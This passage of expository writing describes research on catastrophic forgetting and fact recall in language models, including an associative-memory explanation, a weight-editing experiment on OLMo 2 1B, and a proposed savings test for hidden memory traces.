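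Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a small associative memory in which all keys share a component. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the early updates shift the memory's output in the same direction, and the shared component extends this shift to every old fact. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 5, another old answer 3 and the new answers 1. A shift that adds 6 to the new answers raises them to 7, so the model gets the question wrong. The right answer still scores higher than the other old one, however, and subtracting the shift would put it back on top.

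They tested this in OLMo 2 1B by splitting the change in each weight matrix into outer products, as Muon does with gradients, and removing only the largest one. This restored most of the lost recall, whereas removing a random outer product of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest one also worked after training on real products and their manufacturers, when recall had not recovered by itself. At the same accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had, so the edit did more than undo the fine-tuning.

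The slow decline remained after the edit. In the theory, this decline comes from changes specific to each old fact, which accumulate and don't cancel. This is probably the more relevant kind of forgetting for pretraining, where the text is mixed and the answers come from the entire vocabulary. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from the whole range in a small transformer, the loss was steady, with no collapse and recovery. By this account, the billions of tokens between two mentions of a rare fact mostly erase the stored fact gradually instead of blocking its recall. Nobody has yet confirmed this for real facts in a pretraining run, and the OLMo test used old facts that the model already knew well.

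A second exposure could test whether forgotten facts leave a trace in the weights. Psychologists measure hidden memories by savings, the reduced effort of learning something again. Researchers could insert a set of rare facts once, wait until their probabilities return to the original level, and insert them again alongside facts the model has never seen. If the old facts gained more from this exposure than the new ones, the weights must have kept a trace of them. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, the first exposure produced the largest jump, which is no sign of savings, but their exposures were only 100 steps apart, so most of the earlier gain was still visible at the next exposure.
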